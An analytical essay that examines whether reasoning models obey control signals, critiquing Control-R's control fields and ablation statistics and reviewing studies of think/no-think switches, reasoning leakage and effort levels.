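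*HelpSteer2* gives some idea of how noisy real ratings are. At least three people rated each chatbot response on five attributes, and their agreement was measured with a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the first round, agreement was 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence. These rose to 0.79 and 0.43 after clearer guidelines, extra reviews and the removal of about half of all annotations. The coherence figure may be low partly because the responses were so similar in coherence, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and the statistic tends to be low when scores barely vary. Control-R also has a coherence field, and its scores come from a single pass by a single model. The *HelpSteer2* figures measure agreement between people rather than accuracy, so they can't be used directly in the formula above, but they suggest that some fields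 are much noisier than others.

### Most of the help comes early

Castillo and colleagues also split the value of the signal into separate contributions from each token. For a reasoning trace, the sum is

$$I(R;C \mid q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(r_t;C \mid q, r_{<t})$$

Each term measures how much the string helps predict one token when the student already has the earlier ones. No term can be negative, but many can be close to zero, because the student can soon infer the trace's style from the earlier tokens.

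In the 70/30 example with random mistakes, suppose that 90% of long traces begin with "Okay", compared with 10% of short ones. At the first token, the student has no text to judge the style from, so the field provides 0.26 bits, more than half of its total of 0.46. If the next two tokens are equally informative, the first three account for 0.40 bits, leaving 0.06 bits for the rest of the trace, which may run to thousands of tokens.

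This is why a control code can be useful before any text exists. Keskar and colleagues pointed out that their codes influence even the first token, which an ordinary language model must predict without any preceding text. Higuchi and colleagues' results show that the text takes on this role as it gets longer. They trained simple classifiers to predict the grammar labels from a model's internal activations. With only five tokens of text, the classifiers performed at about chance on models trained with three or five labels, and much better on a model trained without any. By 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

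Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, measured how extra information affects the loss on each word. Their models compress a sentence into a list of numbers, then rebuild it from left to right using the list. On 15-word sentences, the list lowered the loss mainly on the first couple of words and near the end, by around half in their larger setting. The models had learned to store the opening words and the sentence's length. The comparison with control fields is loose, because a field's content is fixed rather than learned. But a field that correlates with length should also help near the end of a trace, where the student has to predict whether the teacher stops.

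Other fields may matter in the middle of a trace. It is hard to predict from the opening whether the teacher will make a mistake in step 12 and correct it, so "error_correction" could help most where the mistake occurs. Similarly, "strategy_switching" could help where one method has failed and the teacher either tries another or persists.

For fields that describe the overall style, though, the student may learn to use the control string for the opening and the preceding text for everything after it. In the training data, a trace that starts out brief usually stays brief, so the student gets little practice at returning to the requested style after drifting. Castillo and colleagues splice unrelated segments together during pretraining, partly to make the earlier text a less reliable guide, but Control-R does nothing similar.

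The early tokens are also the best place to look for evidence that a student uses its control string. One could swap the control strings on some of the teacher's traces and measure how much the loss rises on the first hundred tokens. The increase might be too small to notice if it were averaged over whole traces.

### What the loss leaves open

During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but when a user runs it, it has to continue from its own. Suppose the user asks for a short trace and the student happens to start with "Okay, let me think carefully". That opening is evidence for a long trace, so the student may well continue in that style. Training does not sample such traces from the student or give it feedback when they miss the request.

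The loss also doesn't treat the ratings as a scale, because it depends only on the probability the student gives to the teacher's exact tokens. If the string contains "search_depth: 8", a student that would write a trace rated 7 doesn't necessarily have a lower loss than one that would write a trace rated 2. The student may still learn that 7 is close to 8, since similar traces tend to get similar scores and Qwen2.5 already encoded the order of the numbers, but the objective doesn't require it.

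Another gap concerns how often each request appears. The amount by which a student's loss exceeds the lowest possible value is

$$\sum_{q,C} p(q)\,p(C \mid q)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(R \mid q,C)\,\|\,P_\theta(R \mid q,C)\big)$$

so each error counts in proportion to how often the question and the string occur together. An ideal student would get every pair right as long as each one occurred at all. A student with limited capacity does better by concentrating on the common pairs and neglecting the rare ones, which are the counterfactual requests.

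Wang and colleagues face the same mismatch in *HelpSteer2*. They define an ideal model that starts from the responses a language model would normally give and favors those that a rating model would score as requested:

$$P(y \mid a,x)\propto P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and a the requested ratings. They want this model to work for ratings chosen independently of the prompt, as a user might choose them. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the right loss for that purpose if the training data pairs prompts and ratings independently too. Wang and colleagues say that this is generally not the case, and their revised method trains on weighted samples from the model instead.

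If a pair never occurs, its weight is zero, so what the student does with it doesn't affect the loss. Two students could have the same loss even though one follows unfamiliar strings and the other ignores them. Higuchi and colleagues found nearly equal losses with very different behavior, although their case involved missing labels rather than new combinations. They compared a model trained with all five labels to one trained with none, and gave neither any labels at test time. At token position 5, the losses were 0.8866 and 0.8867. But when completing a sentence from its first five tokens, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time and the other never did. With 25 tokens to start from, both succeeded more than 80% of the time.

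If the string of all 9s used in Control-R's main tests never occurred in training, the loss did not constrain how the model responds to it. Training examples with strings of 8s and 9s are probably similar enough to guide that response. The training data may contain nothing similar to a string that specifies great depth, no checking and high efficiency.

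## Did the Control-R model obey its fields?

Zhang and colleagues ran Control-R-32B with different field values but measured only whether its answers were correct. The results could mean that the model partly obeys its fields, but they are explained at least as well if it only needs a control string to be present.

### How to test obedience

The simplest test of search_depth keeps the other ten fields at 5 and runs the same questions with search_depth at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the model obeys, its traces should get deeper as the setting rises. Changing several fields at once makes it unclear which of them had an effect. Their effects can also cancel out, for instance if a higher depth value lengthens the traces and a higher efficiency value shortens them.

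An annotator then rates the new traces without seeing the control strings, because a rater who knows that the user requested 9 may overrate a trace's depth. GPT-4o shouldn't be the only annotator. If it wrongly rated long traces as deep when it labeled the training data, the student could learn to write long traces, and GPT-4o would again rate them as deep. Human raters or a different model are less likely to make the same mistake, and a program can exactly count features such as tokens.

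Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) used measures of this kind in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, longer or more formal, and scored the results with fixed formulas so that evaluator mistakes wouldn't look like model mistakes. They also sampled their requests evenly. Real users often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter, so a test built from real chats is a poor measure of how models handle the rare combination. The equivalent for control fields is to include counterfactual requests, such as a shallow trace for a hard problem.

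Chang and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts. Miscalibration is too much or too little change in the requested attribute, and side effects are changes in attributes that the user wanted to keep. For example, take a trace that measures 5 for search depth and 5 for error detection. The user raises the requested depth to 8, and the new trace measures 7 for depth but also 7 for error detection. Depth rose by two of the three requested points, so miscalibration is 1/3. The side effect is the unrequested movement as a share of the total distance moved:

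$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}}\approx 0.71$$

Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.718 in the rewriting test, the best of the Llama models compared. Control-R's fields may well have similar side effects, because its training scores were probably correlated.

A trace can also change without the model obeying the field. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) describes a failed attempt to vary the format of a model's answer while keeping its reasoning the same. The new format instruction changed the reasoning trace too, which the paper attributes to "ordinary prompt sensitivity". Changing an 8 to a 2 in a control string could likewise change the trace without making it any shallower.

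Shuffled fields help tell the two apart. The tester moves the eleven values around at random, so the string looks normal but specifies something different. If the model obeys the fields, its traces should follow the shuffled values. If the traces look the same on every measure, the values have little effect on them.

The tester also needs to know how much traces differ by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. The same test for Control-R would compare the traces from two runs with the same string.

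A positive control checks that the test can detect a difference known to exist, such as one between a full trace and the same trace with its checking removed. One experiment in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* failed its positive control. The researchers planted a wrong conclusion at the end of each trace and expected the model's choice to follow it at least 90% of the time. The choice followed it in 10.3% of cases by one measure and 50.0% by another, so the researchers declared the experiment void.

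Comparing the Control-R model with one trained on the same traces without fields would show how much the fields add to accuracy. Wang and colleagues included such a baseline in *HelpSteer*. They also had volunteers rank responses shown in random order, without telling them which model wrote each one.

Control-R includes almost none of these tests.

| Test | Did Zhang and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|
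| One field changed at a time | No, they changed all eleven together |
| Blind ratings of the new traces | No, they report only accuracy for each setting |
| Counterfactual requests | Partly: they set every field to 0 on hard problems, but did not measure the traces |
| Shuffled values | No |
| Repeated runs of each setting | None reported |
| A model trained on the same traces without fields | No, they removed the string from the finished model |

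### The ablation

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or alters part of a system to see what that part contributes. They compared five conditions on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and MATH500, which has 500 problems drawn from MATH. The table adds the number of problems each percentage corresponds to.

| Condition | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 13.3% (4 of 30) | 81.6% (408 of 500) |
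| Control-R-32B, no control fields | 6.67% (2) | 3.2% (16) |
| Control-R-32B, all fields at 0 | 63.3% (19) | 91.4% (457) |
| Control-R-32B, all fields at 5 | 63.3% (19) | 91.8% (459) |
| Control-R-32B, all fields at 9 | 70.0% (21) | 93.2% (466) |

The Control-R paper concludes that the fields are necessary, because without them the trained model did worse than the original Qwen model. It also concludes that higher settings help, with "minimal sensitivity in MATH500 but a notable impact on AIME2024", where the difference was between 19 problems solved and 21.

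### Is a gap of two problems meaningful?

A model that samples its tokens can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, and another 30 problems might have suited it better or worse. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, for a share p of n questions answered correctly it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

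This gives standard errors of 8.4 percentage points for 21 of 30 and 8.8 points for 19 of 30. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 12.1 points. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of raising the fields from 0 to 9 runs from 17 points worse to 30 points better. On MATH500, the difference is 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.7, and the interval runs from 1.5 points worse to 5.1 points better.

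These intervals treat the two runs as if they had used different problems. Both runs used the same ones, so a paired comparison, which looks only at the problems where the runs disagree, could be more precise. On AIME, it still wouldn't be enough to show that the setting made a difference. In the best case for the fields, the model at 9 solved the same 19 problems as the model at 0 and two more. If the setting made no difference, two disagreements would both favor the same setting by chance half the time.

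For MATH500, a paired comparison requires results for each problem, which Zhang and colleagues don't give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. By that rule, the standard error here is 1.1 to 1.3 points, so the observed difference is about one and a half standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two.

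Other work on small mathematics tests has found differences of this size between runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens sampled. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on the smallest tests. They recommend at least ten runs for a test the size of AIME. In *KACE* (2026), three runs of one method solved 20, 19 and 16 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, a wider spread than Control-R's gap between settings. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) calls accuracy comparisons on that test "questionable" for the same reason.

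How many answers would it take to detect a real difference of five points? Miller gives a formula for the number of questions. If each setting answers every question once and all the answers are independent, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference to be detected and the two z values set the acceptable risk of error. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, they are 1.96 and 0.84. At an accuracy of about 65%, the formula gives

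$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.2275+0.2275)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}430$$

answers per setting, or about 48 runs through AIME 2024. Repeated answers to the same 30 problems aren't truly independent, though. They would show precisely how the settings compare on those problems, but the result might not hold for others.

The formula also gives the smallest difference that a test would reliably detect for a given number of answers. This is about 35 points with 30 answers per setting, and about 5 points with 500 answers and an accuracy near 92%. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the standard error from sampling different answers, but not the standard error from the choice of questions. More runs would therefore help considerably on MATH500, where Wang found that the sampling error is typically more than twice the error from the choice of questions.

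### Eleven dials or one switch?

Zhang and colleagues intend a higher setting in each field to produce more of that attribute. But the control string appeared in every training example the paper describes, so its presence alone could trigger the trained style of long reasoning, whatever numbers it contains. That would explain why the ablation shows a large gap between having a string and having none, but only small gaps between settings.

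The all-0 condition provides the best evidence because accuracy directly measures the correctness field. The model did not obey that field, since it answered 457 of 500 MATH500 questions correctly when asked for "correctness: 0". The training data contained very few wrong answers, though, so the failure may not extend to other fields.

Accuracy also suggests that Control-R-32B didn't obey a search depth of 0, which means that a trace should stop after a step or two. At that setting it solved 19 of the AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which hadn't trained on the long traces, solved 4. A model is unlikely to solve 15 more competition problems with only a step or two of reasoning, so Control-R-32B probably still wrote long traces. MATH500 is weaker evidence because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 408 of those problems.

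The model may still have partly obeyed its fields. The traces at 0 could have been half as long as those at 9 with little loss of accuracy, since Hassid and colleagues found that a model's shortest traces were right more often than its longest. The all-0 string also combines incompatible settings. A trace can't both stop almost immediately (search_depth: 0) and make many useless attempts (efficiency: 0), so even a perfectly obedient model could not satisfy every field.

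Similar scores also don't prove that the values have no effect on accuracy. Proving that requires enough data to rule out any difference large enough to matter. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many questions are needed to show that a compressed model is within 2 points of the original. It takes 2,164 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 749 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, because the original and compressed models disagreed on fewer GPQA questions. Control-R's single run on MATH500 could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

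Deciding the question by measuring the traces would take much less data. Suppose an annotator rates the depth of two traces per problem, one for each setting, and the differences in ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. Miller's formula then requires 7.85 × 2² / 1², or about 31 problems, to detect an average shift of one point, compared with some 1,430 answers to detect a five-point change in accuracy. AIME 2024 is almost large enough. Zhang and colleagues had already generated traces at all three settings, so they could have counted the tokens without any further runs.

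### Why did the scores collapse without fields?

When Zhang and colleagues removed the control string, Control-R-32B's correct answers on MATH500 fell from 466 to 16. They take this as evidence that control fields are necessary, but a model can learn to reason about as well without them. Bespoke Labs trained Bespoke-Stratos-32B from the same Qwen model, without fields, on traces that Control-R's data also includes. It solved 19 problems on AIME 2024 (63.3%) and 465 on MATH500 (93.0%), nearly the same as Control-R-32B. Control-R-32B seems to need the fields because it was trained with them, and leaving the string out of some training examples might have prevented the drop.

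The grading may also explain part of the collapse. A program used regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to extract each final answer, and it counted a response as wrong if it found none. A response with the right number in the wrong place would therefore score the same as one with no solution. Bespoke Labs found that NovaSky had earlier lost many correct solutions to faulty answer extraction.

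The low scores without fields may reflect a formatting problem. The model scored 6.67% on AIME and 3.2% on MATH500, even though AIME problems are much harder than most of MATH500 and every other condition in the ablation scored far higher on MATH500. The AIME score represents only two solved problems, too few to show that the model did better on AIME. Still, a model that had only become worse at mathematics should solve many of the easier problems, whereas unextractable answers or unfinished responses would affect easy and hard problems alike.

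Zhang and colleagues don't report how many responses lacked an extractable answer, or whether the no-field prompt kept the instruction to put the final answer in a box. If they removed that instruction along with the string, the program would have missed many answers for that reason alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that prompt format affects accuracy, particularly for models trained to follow instructions, and they recommend publishing all model outputs. Zhang and colleagues' outputs would settle this question. Regrading would be another useful check. *STEPS* (2026) regraded its baseline's answers with a combination of four methods, and the scores changed by at most 0.03 points.

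If the collapse is real, it shows that the model depends on the string, but not that it uses the values. Testing the model with a string of random numbers, or with nothing between the tags, would help show whether it uses them.

### Problems in the reported numbers

The text of *Control-R* gives a MATH500 score of 91.6% for fields set to 0 or 5, but the table lists 91.4% and 91.8%. Since 91.6% is the average of the two, this is probably loose wording. The main results table also lists a score of 78.3% on the first half of AIME 2025 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but the appendix lists that score for the later o1.

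A more serious problem is that a table of trace lengths gives an average below the minimum in five of its eight rows. The table lists the longest, shortest and average trace for correct and wrong answers on four tests. On AIME 2024, for instance, the shortest correct trace has 2,024 tokens and the average is 186. The counts of the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, have the same error in the same five rows.

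A wrong divisor would explain this. If someone divided each row's total tokens by 743, the number of questions in all four tests (500 + 198 + 30 + 15), instead of by the number of responses in that row, the averages would come out much too low. Correcting the divisor puts every average back between its minimum and maximum. The table below shows the corrected averages for three of the tests, with response counts based on Control-R's main scores.

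| Test and outcome | Responses | Shortest trace | Reported average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, correct | 466 | 611 | 1,688 | 2,700 |
| MATH500, wrong | 34 | 1,232 | 282 | 6,200 |
| GPQA-Diamond, correct | 121 | 377 | 806 | 5,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond, wrong | 77 | 558 | 654 | 6,300 |
| AIME 2024, correct | 21 | 2,024 | 186 | 6,600 |
| AIME 2024, wrong | 9 | 6,859 | 174 | 14,300 |

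This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, it would reverse one of the paper's findings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correct answers generally have longer traces, but in the recalculated figures, wrong answers have longer traces on every test. That agrees with Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found across six tests that longer responses were more often wrong, even when the model hadn't reached its length limit. The reversal would also weaken the case for high settings, because a deeper or longer search may not make the answer more likely to be right.

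This table is the only measurement of trace length in the paper, and it doesn't separate the traces by field setting.

Control-R's training data included a random sample of MATH problems, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the MATH500 test problems. A model that had seen some of the test problems during training could answer those correctly at any setting, which would make accuracy differ less between settings.

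### Replications and later versions

Control-R's scores are too old to show how good current models are. *STEPS* reports 96.8% on MATH500 and 76.25% on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of the size of Control-R-32B. The 95% interval for the AIME score runs from 62.5% to 87.9%, and *STEPS* does not treat single AIME gaps as significant. Even in 2025, Control-R's claim to the best results among 32-billion-parameter models rested on a lead of one problem on each of the two tests over the next model in its comparison. The ablation is now useful only for comparing settings of the same model.

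No one seems to have published a replication or a test of individual fields. The model's Hugging Face page repeats the paper's scores and documents only the string of all 9s. The site's page for the paper by Zhang and colleagues links to no models, and its only comments are the abstract and an automated list of similar papers.

Ctrl-R is a different method from Control-R, not a later version of it. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) introduced Ctrl-R as a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. During training, a separate statistical model steers those attempts toward chosen reasoning patterns. The researchers then count how often the patterns appear in the trained model's answers to MATH500. Zhang and colleagues report no such count for any of Control-R's fields.

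## Do models obey simpler signals, such as think/no-think switches and effort levels?

Many current models offer simpler controls than Control-R's eleven fields. A think/no-think switch sets whether the model reasons before it answers, and an effort level sets how much it reasons. Both mainly affect length, which a program can count, so researchers have measured obedience to them far more directly than obedience to Control-R's fields.

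### How developers train a switch

The developer collects some responses that contain a full reasoning trace before the answer and others that contain only the answer. The developer tags each question to match its response, for example with "/think" for a full trace and "/no_think" for a direct answer, and then fine-tunes the model on the mixture with the ordinary loss. The tag is in effect a control field with two values.

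A think/no-think switch should be easier to learn than Control-R's control fields. The labels contain no errors, because the developer knows which responses include a trace, and both values are common in the data. An ideal student model would never write a full trace after "/no_think", because its training data contains no examples of that.

Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, also changes where the model starts writing. In think mode, the model writes its trace between two markers that open and close a thinking block. In no-think mode, the prompt already contains both markers with nothing between them, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The model continues as if it had finished thinking, but it can still reason in the visible answer. Such reasoning would be leakage, which means that behavior trained under one setting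 appears when the user has requested another.

### Qwen3's no-think mode

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the HelpSteer team) tested Qwen3-8B in think and no-think modes. The baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. The paper also counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The averages in the last column assume ten responses per question, as the accuracy figures imply.

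| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | "Wait" words per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, think | 92.8% | 4,384 | 16.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B, no-think | 82.9% | 958 | 0.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, think | 63.3% | 11,394 | 40.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B, no-think | 24.0% | 4,062 | 0.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, think | 59.1% | 7,451 | 33.4 |
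| | Qwen3-8B, no-think | 47.9% | 1,365 | 0.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |

No-think mode shortens the output by 64% on AIME and by about 80% on the other two tests. The output is still longer than the baseline's, which Wang and colleagues interpret as leakage. Some of the extra text clearly is leakage. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty and then wrote "Wait — this is not correct" in the middle of its visible solution. But the two models differ in more than the switch, and some of the extra length may be there because the newer model writes fuller solutions.

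Wang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge whether outputs contained reasoning, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of the no-think outputs from three sizes of Qwen3. These figures probably overstate the leakage, because the example prompt in the paper tells the model to "reason step by step", and the judge could count an ordinary worked solution as reasoning. On MATH500, the judge found reasoning in 92% of Qwen3-8B's no-think outputs, but at most 113 of those 500 or more outputs contained a reflection word, since there were only 113 such words in total. Running the judge on the baseline's outputs would have shown how often it labels ordinary solutions as reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), which separates the two modes in the model's architecture, more cautiously describes no-think mode as a softened form of thinking.

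### One mode or both?

A better test compares models that differ only in their training data. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 mathematics examples each. The first copy saw only full traces from DeepSeek-R1, the second only direct answers, and the third a mixture of the two in a ratio of about 5 to 4. These are the results on MATH500:

| Training data | Mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | "Wait" words, all responses |
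|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces only | think | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Mixture | think | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Mixture | no-think | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Direct answers only | no-think | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |

The mixture hardly affected think mode, but in no-think mode the mixed model wrote almost seven times as much as the model trained only on direct answers.

An average of 2,971 tokens could mean that every output was somewhat too long, or that many were full reasoning traces and the rest were direct answers. Suppose a share s of the outputs were full traces of 4,539 tokens and the others were direct answers of 430. Then

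$$4{,}539\,s+430\,(1-s)=2{,}971$$

which gives s ≈ 0.62. The "wait" counts give nearly the same share, since 64,622 / 105,655 ≈ 0.61. Both figures fit a model that ignored the no-think tag 61–62% of the time and obeyed it otherwise.

Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation, and averages alone can't confirm it. A model that wrote 2,971 tokens with 13 "wait" words every time would produce the same averages. The calculation also fits accuracy less well, predicting about 73% when the model scored 77.4%. The model may have written full traces mostly for the problems where they helped. A histogram of output lengths would show whether the outputs fell into two separate groups.

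The same model appears to separate its modes much better on AIME 2024, but the no-think figures in the main table may be a copying error. That table lists 12,615 tokens and 15,217 "wait" words in think mode, compared with 854 tokens and one "wait" in no-think mode. An appendix table lists a model with the same MATH500 results and the same think-mode AIME results, after rounding, but its no-think AIME average is 5,744 tokens and its accuracy is 23.3%, compared with 5% in the main table. The main table's no-think length and accuracy also match, to two decimal places, those of another model trained on 140,000 examples. The appendix caption describes a different training method, so it isn't clear from the labels which figure is right. If 5,744 is correct, the share of full traces on AIME is about 43% by the length calculation, and the model leaked heavily on both tests.

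### Four ways to reduce leakage

Wang and colleagues then looked for training choices that shorten no-think outputs. The table shows their results on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 609 tokens and 75.0% accuracy before this training.

| Change | Training data | No-think tokens | No-think accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 20,000 examples | 2,214 | 60.1% |
| | 40,000 | 1,438 | 62.1% |
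| | 80,000 | 1,086 | 63.2% |
| | 140,000 | 776 | 63.9% |
| Different questions for the two modes (40,000 examples) | same questions | 1,438 | 62.1% |
| | different questions | 943 | 61.8% |
| More no-think data (80,000 examples) | about 1 think to 1 no-think | 1,086 | 63.2% |
| | 1 to 2 | 761 | 66.8% |
| Reasoning first, mixing second (80,000 examples) | mixed from the start | 1,086 | 63.2% |
| | two phases | 640 | 51.9% |

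More data helped a lot on mathematics but much less elsewhere. On GPQA's science questions, increasing the examples from 20,000 to 140,000 only reduced the no-think average from 5,503 tokens to 4,583, while the original model wrote 977. The training examples were all mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a rule that only partly carried over to other subjects. Control-R had about as many examples as the 40,000 here, but they had to teach eleven fields instead of one switch.

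The benefit of using different questions is surprising, because showing each question with both tags should make the model rely on the tag. The unpaired data may help because it covers about twice as many questions for the same number of examples. The effect may also be specific to Qwen. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using different questions shortened outputs only from 1,118 to 1,097 tokens at 40,000 examples, and made them slightly longer at 20,000.

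Adding no-think data lowered think-mode accuracy on AIME, an effect Wang and colleagues understate when they call think mode "largely unaffected". Qwen's accuracy fell from 27.7% with an even mixture to 25.0% at a 1:2 ratio of think to no-think data and 20.6% at 1:4. Llama's fell from 20.3% with the even mixture to 5.3% at 1:4. Going from 1:2 to 1:4 didn't even shorten Qwen's no-think outputs on MATH500, which averaged 789 tokens.

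In two-phase training, the model first learns from full traces alone and then from the mixture. This shortened Qwen's no-think outputs at every data size. It also lowered their accuracy from 62.1% to 43.5% at 40,000 examples, but only slightly at 140,000. The length of Llama's outputs on MATH500 changed little.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training in two phases works because learning to reason and learning to answer briefly interfere when trained together. Long traces dominate the training signal, so the model has trouble learning to be brief. If it already knows how to reason, the second phase only has to teach it when to do so. They call this interpretation plausible but haven't tested it. A rough estimate supports it. If the training responses were about as long as the outputs on MATH500, full traces would supply 93% of the tokens in a 5-to-4 mixture. One could test the interpretation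 by giving direct-answer tokens more weight in the loss. If interference is the cause, leakage should fall without a separate first phase.

Their final recipe trains in two phases on 140,000 examples. It uses the same questions for both modes because different ones would have left fewer examples. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut the average no-think response on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the number of "wait"s from 5,917 to 522. A second evaluation of the recipe found 1,535 "wait"s at nearly the same average length, so a few runaway responses may account for much of the count. Leakage remained larger outside mathematics. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model wrote 736 tokens per answer in no-think mode, compared with 17 for the original model.

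### Later training can bring the reasoning back

Some developers train a finished model further in no-think mode to make its quick answers more accurate. Zhu and colleagues did this to Qwen3 using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's no-think accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13.0. In think mode, the original Qwen3 models averaged 16,000–18,000 tokens and about 120–130 reflection words.

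Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model had learned a new problem-solving method that happened to resemble its old thinking. They multiplied the weight changes from training by as much as three. The altered model began writing the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open. It did so in 51% of responses when the changes were tripled, whereas the model before training did so in none of 1,260 responses. The marker typically appeared 91% of the way through a response, almost exactly where it appears in think mode. Accuracy rose to 72%, below the 74% that the original model reached in think mode.

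Another experiment changed the model's activations while it was writing. Restoring the original values of the small part that separates the two modes removed 75% of the accuracy gain.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar conclusion with three models and three training methods, including supervised fine-tuning. They attribute between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gains to leakage. Pushing the models' activations back toward their original no-think state removed much of the gain, while a push of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. A developer who tracks only no-think accuracy could therefore see an improvement when the model is actually getting worse at obeying the no-think switch.

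### Asking for a number of words

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's responses, using prompts that combined a think/no-think instruction with a word count. For full traces, they added "Think carefully before answering. Use about {K} words." after the question. For direct answers, they replaced the first sentence with "Answer directly without thinking." The number K came from the training data, so it worked much like a control field for length.

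The evaluation on GPQA-Diamond used three prompts. The no-think prompt was an instruction to answer directly, and the adaptive prompt was an instruction to think carefully. The think prompt added a target of 3,500 words and ended with the marker that opens a thinking block, which forced the model to begin a reasoning trace.

| Training data | No-think prompt | Adaptive prompt | Think prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
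| Direct answers only | 321 tokens, 34.0% correct | 541, 32.4% | not reported |
| Full traces only | 5,134, 36.3% | 7,817, 37.3% | 8,741, 37.6% |
| Random mixture, 40% full traces | 847, 31.8% | 1,643, 33.2% | 9,155, 36.7% |
| Full traces for hard questions only | 799, 34.5% | 2,033, 35.1% | 7,562, 38.9% |

The model trained only on full traces still wrote 5,134 tokens when prompted not to think, while the models trained on both full traces and direct answers wrote fewer than 900. The training data had less effect on accuracy. Even the model trained only on direct answers came within four percentage points of the one trained only on full traces, with responses 27 times shorter.

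The wording of the prompt had a limited effect on the mixed models. Changing "answer directly" to "think carefully" raised the random mixture's average from 847 tokens to 1,643, but the think prompt raised it to 9,155. The forced marker probably caused much of the increase to 9,155, though the word target also changed. Control-R's test prompt ends with the same marker, so long traces in its tests are equally weak evidence that the model follows its fields.

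Li and colleagues report no results for other values of K in think mode, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model follows the number. Every mixed model went well past the one value they tried, 3,500 words, which is about 5,250 tokens at a rough 1.5 tokens per word. But 3,500 words was the average length of full traces in training, and GPQA's questions may need more reasoning than most of the training questions did.

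### Effort levels

An effort setting usually offers a few named levels, such as low, medium and high. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested this kind of setting on two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. On 168 short arithmetic problems, traces were about equally long at low and high effort. The setting changed trace length somewhat more on tasks that needed longer traces, such as working out relations between items, but its effect was still small compared with the differences in length between tasks.

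Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit. A model that needs only a few lines to add two numbers never reaches the limit, so raising it changes nothing. However, their tasks were easy enough for ordinary volunteers, and most problems may have been too short to show much effect.

Results differ for newer models and harder problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many reasoning tokens GPT-5.4 used on logic problems about what is in front of or behind what. On the main set, it averaged 1,014 tokens at low effort and 2,052 at high effort. On much larger problems, it averaged 3,623 and 15,130. On a reworded but logically equivalent version of those larger problems, it averaged 910 and 16,641.

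Low effort on a very hard problem is a counterfactual request, and GPT-5.4 followed it even though its answers became much less accurate. With 910 tokens, it was right only 53% of the time, close to guessing. High effort also doubled the reasoning on problems that the model already solved 97.7% of the time at low effort. This suggests that the effort level isn't only an upper limit on reasoning, although such a limit would fit the wider gap between low and high effort on larger problems.

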